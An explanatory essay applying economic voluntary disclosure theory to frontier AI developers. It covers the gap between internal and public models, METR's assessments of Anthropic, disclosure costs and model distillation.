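# Voluntary disclosure theory applied to competing AI developers

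## What is being predicted, and what a prediction needs

Voluntary disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies when someone with private, checkable information will choose to reveal it, and what others should conclude if that person stays silent. Economists have worked on it since the early 1980s, mostly to explain how company managers decide whether to publish information such as an earnings forecast or the outcome of a drug trial. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the further examples of students with their grades, presidents with their tax forms and defendants who plead the Fifth Amendment. In all these cases, the holder can withhold the information but cannot disclose a false version of it.

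The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models that outsiders cannot see, with rivals close behind. Every few months they must decide what to disclose. The forecasting problem is to predict whether a developer that has a new capability will reveal it, to whom, and in what form.

A useful forecast of disclosure has to specify the audience and the precision, as well as whether the developer will disclose. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, in which it wrote that AI had sped up its own research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it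 plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A forecast that Anthropic would disclose its research speed-up would have been correct with either wording.

### Four acts of disclosure

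People use "disclosure" for four different acts. A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. It announces a result when it states what a model can do. It shows evidence when it gives outsiders the means to check the statement, such as access to the model, raw internal data or a proof. It publishes the method when it explains how it got the result in enough detail for a competent rival to follow.

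Each can happen without the others. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Few people outside the company could rerun the tests, so the scores amounted to an announcement. They were still somewhat credible, because they were on the record and a later release would expose any inflated score.

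Developers don't always disclose their methods when they release a model. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but was at first secretive about how it was trained, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research. They also write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are useful for predicting AI progress, before Google's DeepMind published them.

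Releasing a model usually produces evidence about it as a by-product, because customers and testers can measure what they can use. The evidence is weaker when the product is a finished application. Buck and Anders expect outsiders to learn less about the underlying models as companies sell coding agents and research assistants instead of direct access to a model.

The fullest recent case of evidence without method is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves. METR could publish its main conclusions freely,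 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore got a result vouched for by an outside assessor, and a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table matters because readers who know that evidence exists can draw conclusions from the fact that it was withheld.

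Showing evidence to a checker can also produce a public verdict that the developer did not write. Anthropic gave METR the private risk report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

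### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal system and its best publicly available one. There would be little to predict if developers released every model the day they finished it. The most recent figures come from METR's November assessment and cover one company. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an account of the assessment by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. An unreleased system labelled Model 4, which finished training in the autumn, scored 178.6. Two public models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. The gap was 4.1 points, about twice the difference between the two public models.

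Another index is not a sound basis for converting those points into months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index. But that gap is between two sets of public models, and Epoch's scale is not comparable to Anthropic's.

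The gap has varied a good deal when measured in time. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten, by Buck and Anders' count. Anthropic published results for Mythos one month after it started using the model internally. Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the delay. They guess that an insider's private information is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but that figure covers the value of all inside knowledge to a safety researcher, not just knowledge of model capability.

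For late 2026, a reasonable but loose working estimate is a lead of weeks to a few months. Anthropic agreed to let METR publish its number, which is a poor guide to the lead at a company that made no such agreement. The lead probably also matters more than its length suggests, for two reasons. First, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. If so, a two-month delay now hides about as much progress as a four-month delay used to. (The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.) Second, a company can run a model internally with far more computing power than any customer buys, so even a public model may do more inside the company than outside.

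The gap distorts outsiders' view of the pace of the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR assessment, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument fails when the chart includes the internal models.

The gap also changes how rivals behave towards each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an earlier METR report as evidence that the gap exists, and models it as a fixed lag, L, before a rival can see a new capability. In the model, two firms have tacitly agreed to advance no faster than safety research does, at speed g, where full speed is 1. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains (1 − g) on its rival per unit of time, so it leads by (1 − g)L when the rival finds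 out. If g is one half and L is four months, that lead is two months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, the agreement survives only if L is below a certain cutoff, so both firms may gain by committing in advance to reveal internal progress early. The model takes the lag as given, whereas disclosure theory studies how firms decide case by case what to show.

### The audiences

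Six groups act on what they learn about a developer's capability, and they do not all act in its favour.

A developer mostly wants investors, customers and recruits to think its capability is high. Investors pay more for a company they believe is ahead. Customers switch to it, although some will put off buying the current model once they hear that a better one is coming soon. Recruits want to work with the strongest systems, and Buck and Anders list early access to new models as an advantage of working at a frontier company.

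Rivals' reactions are harder to predict. A rival that learns another developer has advanced may speed up (pursuit), or it may slow down or give up (deterrence). Smith regards which of these happens as perhaps the most important condition in the literature on disclosure between competitors, and ties it to what the news is about. Competitors tend to produce less after news of one firm's own progress, and more after news that the market as a whole is richer than expected. A breakthrough in AI is plausibly both kinds of news, since it shows that one developer is ahead and that the advance is possible. Charnock and colleagues lean towards pursuit in one case, suggesting that competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own automated research if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use.

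A disclosure can reassure regulators or provoke them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may attract scrutiny by admitting that it runs models with little human oversight, but they also argue that reporting safeguards earns trust. A disclosure can also lead to demands for more. After the METR assessment, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The public acts mostly through the other groups, as voters and buyers, and may react to news of high capability with admiration or alarm.

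Evaluators such as METR are a channel rather than a seventh audience, and they let a developer disclose different things to different groups. Charnock and colleagues base their proposals on this selective disclosure. Developers would publish high-level summaries, send sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties, and in some cases brief auditors first and the public after a short delay. The separation between groups is never perfect. Buck and Anders, for example, report hearing good gossip about one AI company from friends who work at another.

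### A small example

The reasoning tools are easiest to see in a case with one audience. Smith uses students' grade averages, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose a student is applying for a job. In game theory terms, she is the sender, and her true average, which only she knows, is her type. An employer who knows nothing about her expects an average of 3.0.

She could say that her average is 3.9. A student with a 2.1 could just as easily say the same, so the employer has no reason to believe either of them. Or she could show an official transcript, which is verifiable evidence that she can withhold but not alter. Smith notes that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit can likewise make a company's statements credible.

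Now suppose the employer believes that only students with 3.8 or better show their transcripts. A student who shows nothing must then have an average between 2.0 and 3.8, and the employer's best guess for her is the midpoint, 2.9. Lowering the guess from 3.0 to 2.9 because she showed nothing is called updating on silence.

Would students really behave as the employer supposes? Take one with an average of 3.5. If she keeps quiet the employer takes her for a 2.9, and if she shows the transcript he takes her for what she is. She shows it. The employer's belief was wrong, and the situation cannot last. An equilibrium is a situation that can, because beliefs and behaviour fit each other. Write x for the student's average and P(silence) for the employer's guess about a silent student. Smith's definition then has two conditions:

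- P(silence) equals the true average of the students who stay silent.
- A student shows her transcript exactly when x is at least P(silence).

Repeating the correction produces unraveling, in which every type except the worst prefers to disclose. If something stops the process partway, some types disclose and others stay silent, which is called partial disclosure. The type that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent marks the disclosure threshold.

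For an AI developer, the type is how capable its best system is, and the transcript is whatever an outsider can test. The main difference is the audience. The student wants the employer to think as highly of her as possible. A developer wants that from investors, but perhaps not from a regulator that could halt its training runs or a rival that would speed up in response. Silence therefore suggests a weak model when investors matter most, but when regulators or rivals matter more, the developer with the strongest model may be the one that keeps quiet. In that case, an outsider who applied the student's logic would wrongly conclude that the developer's model was weak.

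A prediction about a particular capability therefore requires answers to five questions. It helps to answer them in order, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant.

1. Can the claim be checked? If no outsider could verify it, the developer has only assertion to offer, and silence about it reveals little.
2. What does disclosure cost? Proof takes staff time and computing power, and it may hand over trade secrets or help an attacker.
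3. Does the audience know that there is something to disclose? An employer can hold a missing transcript against a student only if he knows that she has one.
4. How will rivals respond, with pursuit or with deterrence?
5. How will the state respond? A regulator or a court can punish a disclosure, and it can also punish a silence that comes to light later.

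## Why silence should give a developer away

If the employer in the student example keeps correcting his guess, he ends up assuming the worst about anyone who shows nothing. Two papers from 1981 give general versions of this result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, analysed a single seller who knows the quality of his product, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has data about his product. In both models the seller voluntarily reveals everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer would take anything less as bad news.

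### The proof

Suppose AI developers have capability scores from 0 to 100, and outsiders think every score is equally likely. A developer's reward in money, customers and recruits equals the score outsiders believe it has. If only developers above 90 disclose their results, a silent developer could be anywhere from 0 to 90, so outsiders value it at 45. Every developer between 45 and 90 would then gain by disclosing. One at 80, for example, would get 80 instead of 45. Once they disclose too, outsiders value a silent developer at only 22.5, which gives developers between 22.5 and 45 a reason to disclose.

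| Developers that disclose | Value of silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 45 | 45 to 90 |
| Above 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 to 45 |
| Above 22.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 to 22.5 |
| Above 11.25 | 5.6 | 5.6 to 11.25 |

After ten such rounds, only developers below 0.1 are still silent. The rounds are only a way of following the logic, since a developer that can think ahead will disclose at once.

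The same thing happens whatever the shape of the distribution. Let x be a developer's capability, a the lowest possible value and T the disclosure threshold, so that developers above T disclose and the rest stay silent. Outsiders value silence at E[x | x ≤ T], the average capability of developers at or below T. Write f(x) for the density of developers at each value and F(T) for the share at or below T. Smith proves in one line that the average is always less than T:

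E[x | x ≤ T] = (1/F(T)) ∫ x f(x) dx < (1/F(T)) ∫ T f(x) dx = T

Both integrals run from a to T. The inequality holds because the second integral replaces every x with T, which is at least as large. In words, the average of a group is lower than its highest value. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T would have to equal the value of silence, which is impossible for any T above a. The threshold therefore falls to a, and everyone discloses except perhaps the worst type, which does equally well either way.

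That rules out every other outcome, but full disclosure must also be stable. If every developer discloses, outsiders never see one stay silent, so they have no average to calculate. Smith completes the proof by having outsiders assume the worst, a, about any developer that stays silent, so no developer gains by doing so.

In this version the developer has two choices: to show its exact capability or to say nothing. Milgrom lets the seller make any true statement, however vague, about any number of separate measurements. His proof starts from the fact that a seller can always show everything. Whatever he reports instead must therefore leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. If θ is quality, x the seller's data and r(x) his report, then for every x:

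E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

Both sides have the same average, E[θ], over all the data the seller might have, because a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average. Since one side is never larger than the other, they must be equal. On the capability scale, no developer is underrated, because an underrated developer would disclose its data. Buyers' estimates are right on average, so no developer can be overrated either.

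In Grossman's example of a vague statement, a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples says that it contains at least six. The buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. The general rule is to read a vague but truthful statement as the value in its range that suits the speaker least. Applying this rule to Anthropic's public statement about its research speed-up gives the company's private central estimate. A low figure is reassuring in a report about risk, so a sceptic would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as just under two.

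### The conditions

The proof needs five conditions:

- Outsiders can check the evidence.
- Showing it costs nothing.
- Outsiders know that the developer has it.
- Every audience rewards higher capability.
- Outsiders read silence sceptically, and developers expect them to.

AI developers don't fully meet any of the five conditions. Showing evidence is not free. Outsiders can assume that a developer has tested any model it has finished, but they often don't know that the model exists. The other three conditions need more explanation.

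### What outsiders can check

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Any third party can easily weigh the diamond, but nobody can check the boast, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means. Claiming that a model is the most intelligent in the world is like the doctor's boast, while claiming that it answered 412 of 500 named questions correctly is more like stating the diamond's weight.

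A score is like the weight only if someone else can run the model. Grossman's argument only requires that the check be possible after the sale, because a seller who can give a guarantee will give one. Scores published shortly before a release, like those for Mythos, roughly meet that standard, but a score for a system that the developer never intends to release does not. Even a score that outsiders can reproduce may mislead them about capability, because the test questions may have been in the training data. Outsiders may also fail to reproduce an honest score if the developer used more computing power per question than it offers to customers.

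Developers also choose which scores to publish. In Milgrom's model of this choice, a seller holds N measurements and a buyer can take in only k of them. In equilibrium the seller reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he was shown. Suppose a developer launches a model and compares it with its rivals on eight tests, where its smallest lead is three points. If the tests are comparable, a sceptical reader should assume a lead of three points or less on every test the developer leaves out. A reader who assumes this will not be fooled on average, but he still won't know the missing scores.

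An outside evaluation gives the job of checking to someone the public may trust more than the developer. The public then learns only what the evaluator could see and was free to report, and both limits applied to METR at Anthropic. An evaluator can also help the public notice when a developer holds something back. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so always notices when the seller withholds something. Outsiders can rarely verify that statement from an AI company, but METR came close to doing it for them with its table of what it could and could not discuss.

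Computer-checked proofs are the strongest evidence that a developer can publish, although they cover only mathematics and closely related work. Each proof is a file in a formal language that a program checks step by step. Anyone can run the program without access to the model, and the file reveals little about how the developer built the model. A successful check shows that the theorem is true, but outsiders still depend on the company or an evaluator to learn how much of the work the model did, how much help people gave it and how many other problems it failed to solve.

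All three kinds of evidence are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly, or because the developer did not try very hard. For a developer that wants to look strong, this isn't a problem, since statements like "at least 60" are enough for Grossman's argument. But a developer that wants to look weak, perhaps to calm a regulator, would have to prove "at most 40", and a poor test result doesn't prove that. An evaluator with inside access can supply some of the missing evidence by checking how hard the developer tried. Without that check, unraveling fails when developers want to look weak, and a regulator cannot safely infer from a company's silence that its model is dangerous.

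Outsiders may also misread genuine evidence. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, model a firm that pays to publish a verified report, which investors interpret with random error. This error can encourage disclosure, because investors cannot tell the weakest disclosing firm from the better ones.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that outsiders can see that a developer has published an evaluation but cannot understand it. If every developer with capability above T publishes, outsiders value a publisher at the group's average, (100 + T)/2, and a silent developer at T/2. Publishing is then worth 50 points to the developer at the threshold, whatever T is. If outsiders understood the evaluation perfectly, that developer would gain only T/2. This gain shrinks to nothing at the bottom of the capability scale, so even a small disclosure cost would keep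 the weakest developers silent. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, full disclosure continues when costs are small. At higher costs there can be two equilibria, one with much more disclosure than the other. Their result suggests that a technical report few investors understand can still put pressure on the one developer that has not published one.

### Audiences that want different things

The proof relied on the assumption that a developer's reward always rises with its perceived capability. Suppose instead that the reward rises by one point for each point of perceived capability up to 60, where admiration dominates, and falls by one point for each point above 60, where alarm among regulators and rivals dominates. A developer that everyone knows to be at 100 then gets only 20. Assume also that the reward for silence depends on outsiders' average estimate of a silent developer's capability.

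In one equilibrium of this example, developers between about 46 and 74 disclose, while the weakest and strongest stay silent. Outsiders correctly put the silent group's average at about 46, so developers at 20 and 100 are both rewarded better for staying silent than for showing their results. Outsiders can infer that a silent developer is not in the middle, but they need other information to tell whether it is weak or strong. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer with equilibria of this kind, in which firms disclose only moderate values. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in the example if outsiders assume any silent developer is at zero, but it is no longer the only one.

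### Rivals who compete afterwards

Buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models only decide what to buy or pay, but rivals read a disclosure and then compete with the company that made it. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) extended the analysis to parties who can make certified statements to each other before they play a game. It gave sufficient conditions for all private information to come out, and examples in which it does and does not. *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, 2014) later characterised the games in which full disclosure holds up because the other players attribute any departure from it to one particular type.

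The standard example is Cournot competition, in which firms decide at the same time how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm privately knows its own costs. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) summarises the 1990 result for this case: if firms can prove their costs, they will all reveal them.

Their own two-firm example can be used to see why. The price is 3 minus total output. A strong firm has a unit cost of 0 and a weak firm a unit cost of 2. Let each firm have room to produce at most 0.8 units and an even chance of being strong. A strong firm always produces 0.8. The output of a weak firm depends on what it knows about its rival:

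| What the weak firm knows | Its output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| The rival is strong | 0.10 |
| The rival is weak | 0.33 |

A strong firm facing a weak one gains by proving its strength, because the rival then cuts its output from 0.24 to 0.10 and the strong firm's profit rises from 1.57 to 1.68. Since strong firms disclose their costs, a silent firm must be weak.

The result holds only if firms can prove what they disclose. If they could only make claims, a weak firm would claim to be strong to scare its rival into producing less, and neither firm would believe the other. Goltsman and Pavlov show that a neutral mediator can sometimes get firms to report honestly. Each firm reports privately to the mediator, who makes an announcement only if both say they are weak. A weak firm that lies may scare its rival, but it gives up the chance to learn whether its rival is strong. With the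 numbers above, a weak firm does better by being honest if the chance that its rival is strong is at least about 75%. An evaluator that worked with several AI developers could in principle act as this mediator.

For AI developers, the counterpart of output is how hard a company races, so the Cournot result holds only if a developer's disclosure of its strength leads rivals to race less hard. It also matters that the secret in the Cournot model is about a firm's own costs. Learning that a rival produces cheaply does not lower a firm's own costs, but news of an AI breakthrough may help a rival repeat it. If the rival responds by racing harder, the strong developer loses by disclosing, and the unraveling among competitors does not start.

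### When the audience sets the terms

Unraveling can also fail with a single audience that doesn't want to compete with the developer. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study cases in which the audience makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer after seeing the evidence. Their main example is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to her. If she proves that it is worth 80, the monopolist charges 80 and she gains nothing. No buyer strictly gains from revealing her exact value, so buyers can all stay silent, whereas in Grossman's and Milgrom's models some member of every silent group would prefer to reveal its true type.

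A vague disclosure may still help the sender. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the product costs nothing to make. A monopolist who can't tell buyers apart charges 50, so a buyer with a value of 30 doesn't buy. If buyers with values below 50 prove only that fact, the monopolist charges them 25, and the buyer with a value of 30 gains 5. Buyers above 50 stay silent and still pay 50. Ali and colleagues prove that a very wide range of such outcomes can be equilibria, from silence to full disclosure. If the two sides could reach a pair of payoffs when the sender commits in advance to an information policy, they can also reach it, at least approximately, when she decides what to show after learning her type.

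The result holds even when no money changes hands. The paper's second application is a negotiation over policy, in which one side proposes and the other can refuse. A government might want as much outside testing of AI models as it can get, while a developer's ideal is ten days. If the developer dislikes too much testing as strongly as too little, it will accept anything up to 20 days rather than have none. If it proves that its ideal is ten days, the government will propose 20, which leaves the developer no better off than having no agreement.

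An AI developer's incentive to disclose good news depends on whom it is bargaining with. When several investors compete to fund a leading developer, none of them can take all of its gain, so the original argument for disclosure is strong. A developer that depends on one supplier of computing power has less reason to disclose, because if it shows that its next model will be very profitable, the supplier may only charge more for chips.

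### Whether people draw the sceptical inference

The remaining condition is about how people reason. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested it in a laboratory game. Senders had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and receivers acted on what they saw. Players also reported what they expected each other to do. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical of silence.

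Suppose a share n of outsiders naively value a silent developer at 50 on the capability scale, the average of all developers, while the rest correctly value it at T/2, the average of developers below the disclosure threshold T. If rewards depend on the average opinion, silence is worth 50n + (1 − n)T/2. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of 100n/(1 + n). With a tenth of the audience naive, developers below about 9 stay silent. The threshold rises to 20 with a quarter naive, about 33 with half, and only 50 with everyone naive. A naive audience therefore helps weak developers hide, but gives a developer near the top of the field no reason to stay silent.

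Companies outside the laboratory have rarely been free to choose whether to disclose, because American law has required most important financial disclosures since 1934. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) therefore studies the streetcar companies of the 1890s, which were raising money from distant investors to electrify their lines. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, then the leading financial newspaper, began a quarterly supplement on the industry. Companies could publish their earnings in it, and most had no legal duty to do so.

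Most of the other conditions for unraveling held fairly well. Investors could be sure that a company knew its own earnings. The newspaper bore the cost of publication and had a reputation for accuracy. Local competitors and officials could already see how full the streetcars were and what the fares cost, so companies had few secrets to lose. Investors also cared about the numbers, since reported earnings relative to invested capital explained 58% of the differences in share prices.

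The researchers followed companies in the northeastern United States through nine supplements, one from a trade journal in June 1894 and eight from the *Chronicle* up to November 1896. About 75% disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and the share later reached 95%. The researchers counted a company as disclosing from the first time it published, so the share could never fall and would have risen even if companies had published at random. The order in which companies disclosed is better evidence. The average return on capital of the companies that were still silent fell over time, because the relatively better ones kept disclosing. This is the same sequence as in the table of capability scores, but spread over more than a year.

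Bourveau and colleagues explain the delay by how many steps ahead the companies reasoned. On the scale from 0 to 100, a company that expects others to disclose at random will disclose only if it is above 50. One that expects others to reason this way will disclose if it is above 25, and one that thinks a step further will disclose if it is above 12.5. The researchers estimated that many companies started with few steps and learned to take more. This model fitted the data better than one in which every company reasoned perfectly from the start, even after the researchers allowed for disclosure costs, competition and the need to raise capital. They acknowledge that other models of learning could make similar predictions.

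The large AI developers have made disclosure decisions every few months for years, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their silences. Their audiences have had a harder time learning to interpret them. Streetcar investors saw the same measure of the same companies every quarter, but people who follow AI see benchmarks that change from year to year. They learn what a silent developer had only when it releases the model or someone reveals it later. If the developer replaces an internal system without releasing it, they may never learn how far off their guess was.

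## What disclosure costs: verification, trade secrets and security

Unraveling reaches the weakest developer only when disclosure is free. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 article by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia studied costly disclosure. When disclosure has a cost, some developers stay silent even if every outsider reasons perfectly.

### A fixed cost

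Let c be what a developer loses by disclosing, in the same points as its reward. A developer with capability x gets x − c if it discloses and P(silence) if it doesn't. The two are equal at the disclosure threshold T, which gives the equilibrium condition in Smith's notes:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The threshold T must exceed the average capability of the silent group by exactly c. This difference is zero when T is at the bottom of the scale and b − μ when T is at the top, where b is the highest possible capability and μ is the average of all developers. For any c between those values, some threshold satisfies the condition. For many common distributions, including the normal and the uniform, only one threshold does, because the difference increases with T. If c is b − μ or more, even the best developer would rather let outsiders assume it is average than disclose, so nobody discloses.

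Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and developers scoring below a threshold T stay silent, so the silent group's average is T/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, where c is the cost of disclosure. This gives T = 2c. If the cost is 20, every developer below 40 stays silent. A developer at 39 would have 19 points left after disclosing, so it stays silent and outsiders value it at 20. A developer at 100 discloses and keeps 80. If the cost is 50 or more, every developer stays silent.

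The model predicts that the strongest developers disclose, while the middling ones stay silent and can't be told apart from the weak. When disclosure is free, a sceptic can assume that a silent developer is at zero, but when disclosure has a cost of 20, the correct estimate is 20.

The investors in Verrecchia's model also dislike uncertainty. In Zhu's slides on the article, *Verrecchia (1983)*, the price after either disclosure or silence includes a discount for whatever investors still don't know. The discount is larger after silence because investors know less. If it is 3 points larger for silent developers, the threshold in the example falls from 40 to 34.

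The more outsiders already know about a developer, the more likely a given cost is to deter disclosure. Suppose they can infer from a developer's public model that its best internal one scores between 70 and 80. If nobody discloses, they assume a score of 75, so even a developer at 80 gains only 5 points by disclosing, and a cost of 5 is enough to keep every developer silent. If outsiders knew only that the score was between 0 and 100, the same cost would keep only developers below 10 silent. The leading AI companies are closer to the first case, because their public models already reveal much of what their internal ones can do. They have only the remaining difference to disclose, and a modest cost can outweigh the benefit of disclosing it.

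Costly disclosure leaves developers as a group worse off. Outsiders' estimates are right on average, so disclosure moves rewards from weaker developers to stronger ones without raising the total. If disclosure costs 20, three in five developers disclose, and the average reward after that cost falls from 50 to 38. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit never to disclose. Jovanovic argued that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody can lie.

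It also fits AI poorly because regulators and safety researchers can use information about capabilities for purposes other than deciding what to pay a developer. Smith also notes that when disclosure harms a developer by informing its rivals, society may gain from that loss.

### A cost that grows with capability

Suppose instead that disclosure costs a developer a share k of its capability, so that it keeps (1 − k)x. With k at 0.2, the best developer loses 20 points, exactly as before, but one at 10 loses only 2. A developer at the threshold would be indifferent if:

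(1 − k)T = T/2

For k below 1/2, the left side is larger at every T above zero. A developer at any such threshold would therefore rather disclose, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The fixed cost of 20 points kept two-fifths of developers from disclosing, but all of them disclose under a proportional cost that takes the same 20 points from the best developer.

For k between 1/2 and 1, full disclosure and total silence are both equilibria. When k = 0.6, for example, a developer that discloses keeps 40% of the value of its capability. If nobody discloses, outsiders value every developer at 50, and even the best developer would get only 40 by disclosing. If everyone discloses, outsiders would value a silent developer at zero, so each developer prefers to disclose and keep its 40%. Every developer is better off under total silence, because it gets 50 instead of at most 40.

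Total silence is also more stable than full disclosure. Suppose everyone is disclosing and developers below 10 stop by mistake, which makes silence worth 5. A developer at 12 gets only 4.8 by disclosing, so it stops too. The silent group grows by a quarter each round, the reverse of unraveling, and after eleven rounds nobody discloses.

If scores are evenly spread, a developer at the threshold T gains T/2 by separating itself from the silent group. For either kind of cost, the threshold therefore keeps falling as long as the cost at T is less than T/2. A fixed cost stops the fall near the bottom, where developers have little to gain. A cost borne mainly by strong developers may not stop it at all, unless it is at least half the value of their scores.

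Theory alone doesn't show which shape is right. In his survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) found no central paradigm in the literature, only stylised models that each examine a small part of the problem. Smith warns against treating the harm from rivals as a constant, because models that derive rivals' reactions often have no single threshold. For AI developers, the shape has to come from examining each cost in turn.

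### Verification, methods and proof of possibility

*Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defined proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. AI developers face at least five disclosure costs, and the four acts of disclosure don't impose them equally. Publishing a method has the most obvious cost, and the table covers the other three acts.

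| Cost | Announcing a result | Showing evidence | Releasing the model | Does it grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | No | Yes | Little, since users do the testing | Slightly |
| Giving away methods | Little | Some | Some | Depends on how the developer made the advance |
| Teaching rivals that something is possible | Yes, if they believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the size of the surprise |
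| Copying through outputs | No | Little | Yes | Yes, with the lead over the copier |
| Becoming a target for theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, and steeply near the top |

Verification is the disclosure cost that comes closest to being fixed. Smith gives the example of a firm that knows roughly how much carbon it emits but must hire an auditor to convince the market. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic was a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing, and under the rule T = 2c, a cost that small would keep only very weak developers from disclosing.

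The delay is probably a bigger problem than the expense. If a developer's internal lead lasts a few weeks to a few months, 11 weeks of checking can use up most of the time when the result is still news. For a claim about a single unreleased model, it may be quicker to release the model and let customers check. Verification also gets somewhat harder as models become more capable, because testing a system that can work alone for days requires tasks that last for days.

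Ordinary companies offer some evidence of how managers protect trade secrets. Smith cites research showing that firms often redact the contracts they must include in their American securities filings. On conference calls, managers sometimes refuse to answer questions about sums of money, places or dates. In these cases investors know that the manager has the information, so Smith thinks a disclosure cost explains the silence better than ignorance does. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report and OpenAI's early secrecy about o1 fit the same pattern.

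How much a developer loses by revealing a method depends less on how capable the model is than on how the developer built it. One paragraph could be enough for every rival to copy a simple trick, but a rival who reads that an improvement came from ten times as much computing power still has to get the chips.

Rivals can learn from an announcement that something is possible, even if it includes no technical detail. A laboratory that doubts whether a goal can be reached will fund the work more readily once a competitor has reached it, though this doesn't settle whether the news leads rivals to pursue the goal or deters them. Redacting technical details can't hide that the goal is achievable, because the result itself shows it. A developer gives away the most when its result is surprising, since rivals learn little from a score slightly above the last one.

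The first developer to announce a feat gives away the most, because the announcement shows rivals that the feat is possible. Another developer with the same result then reveals much less by announcing it. Announcements of similar advances should therefore cluster, with a wait before the first and short gaps afterwards.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its code by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

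Later accusations were larger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later put the number of training queries linked to Alibaba at 151 million. These counts don't reliably show how fast copying is growing, because they cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have got better at detecting it.

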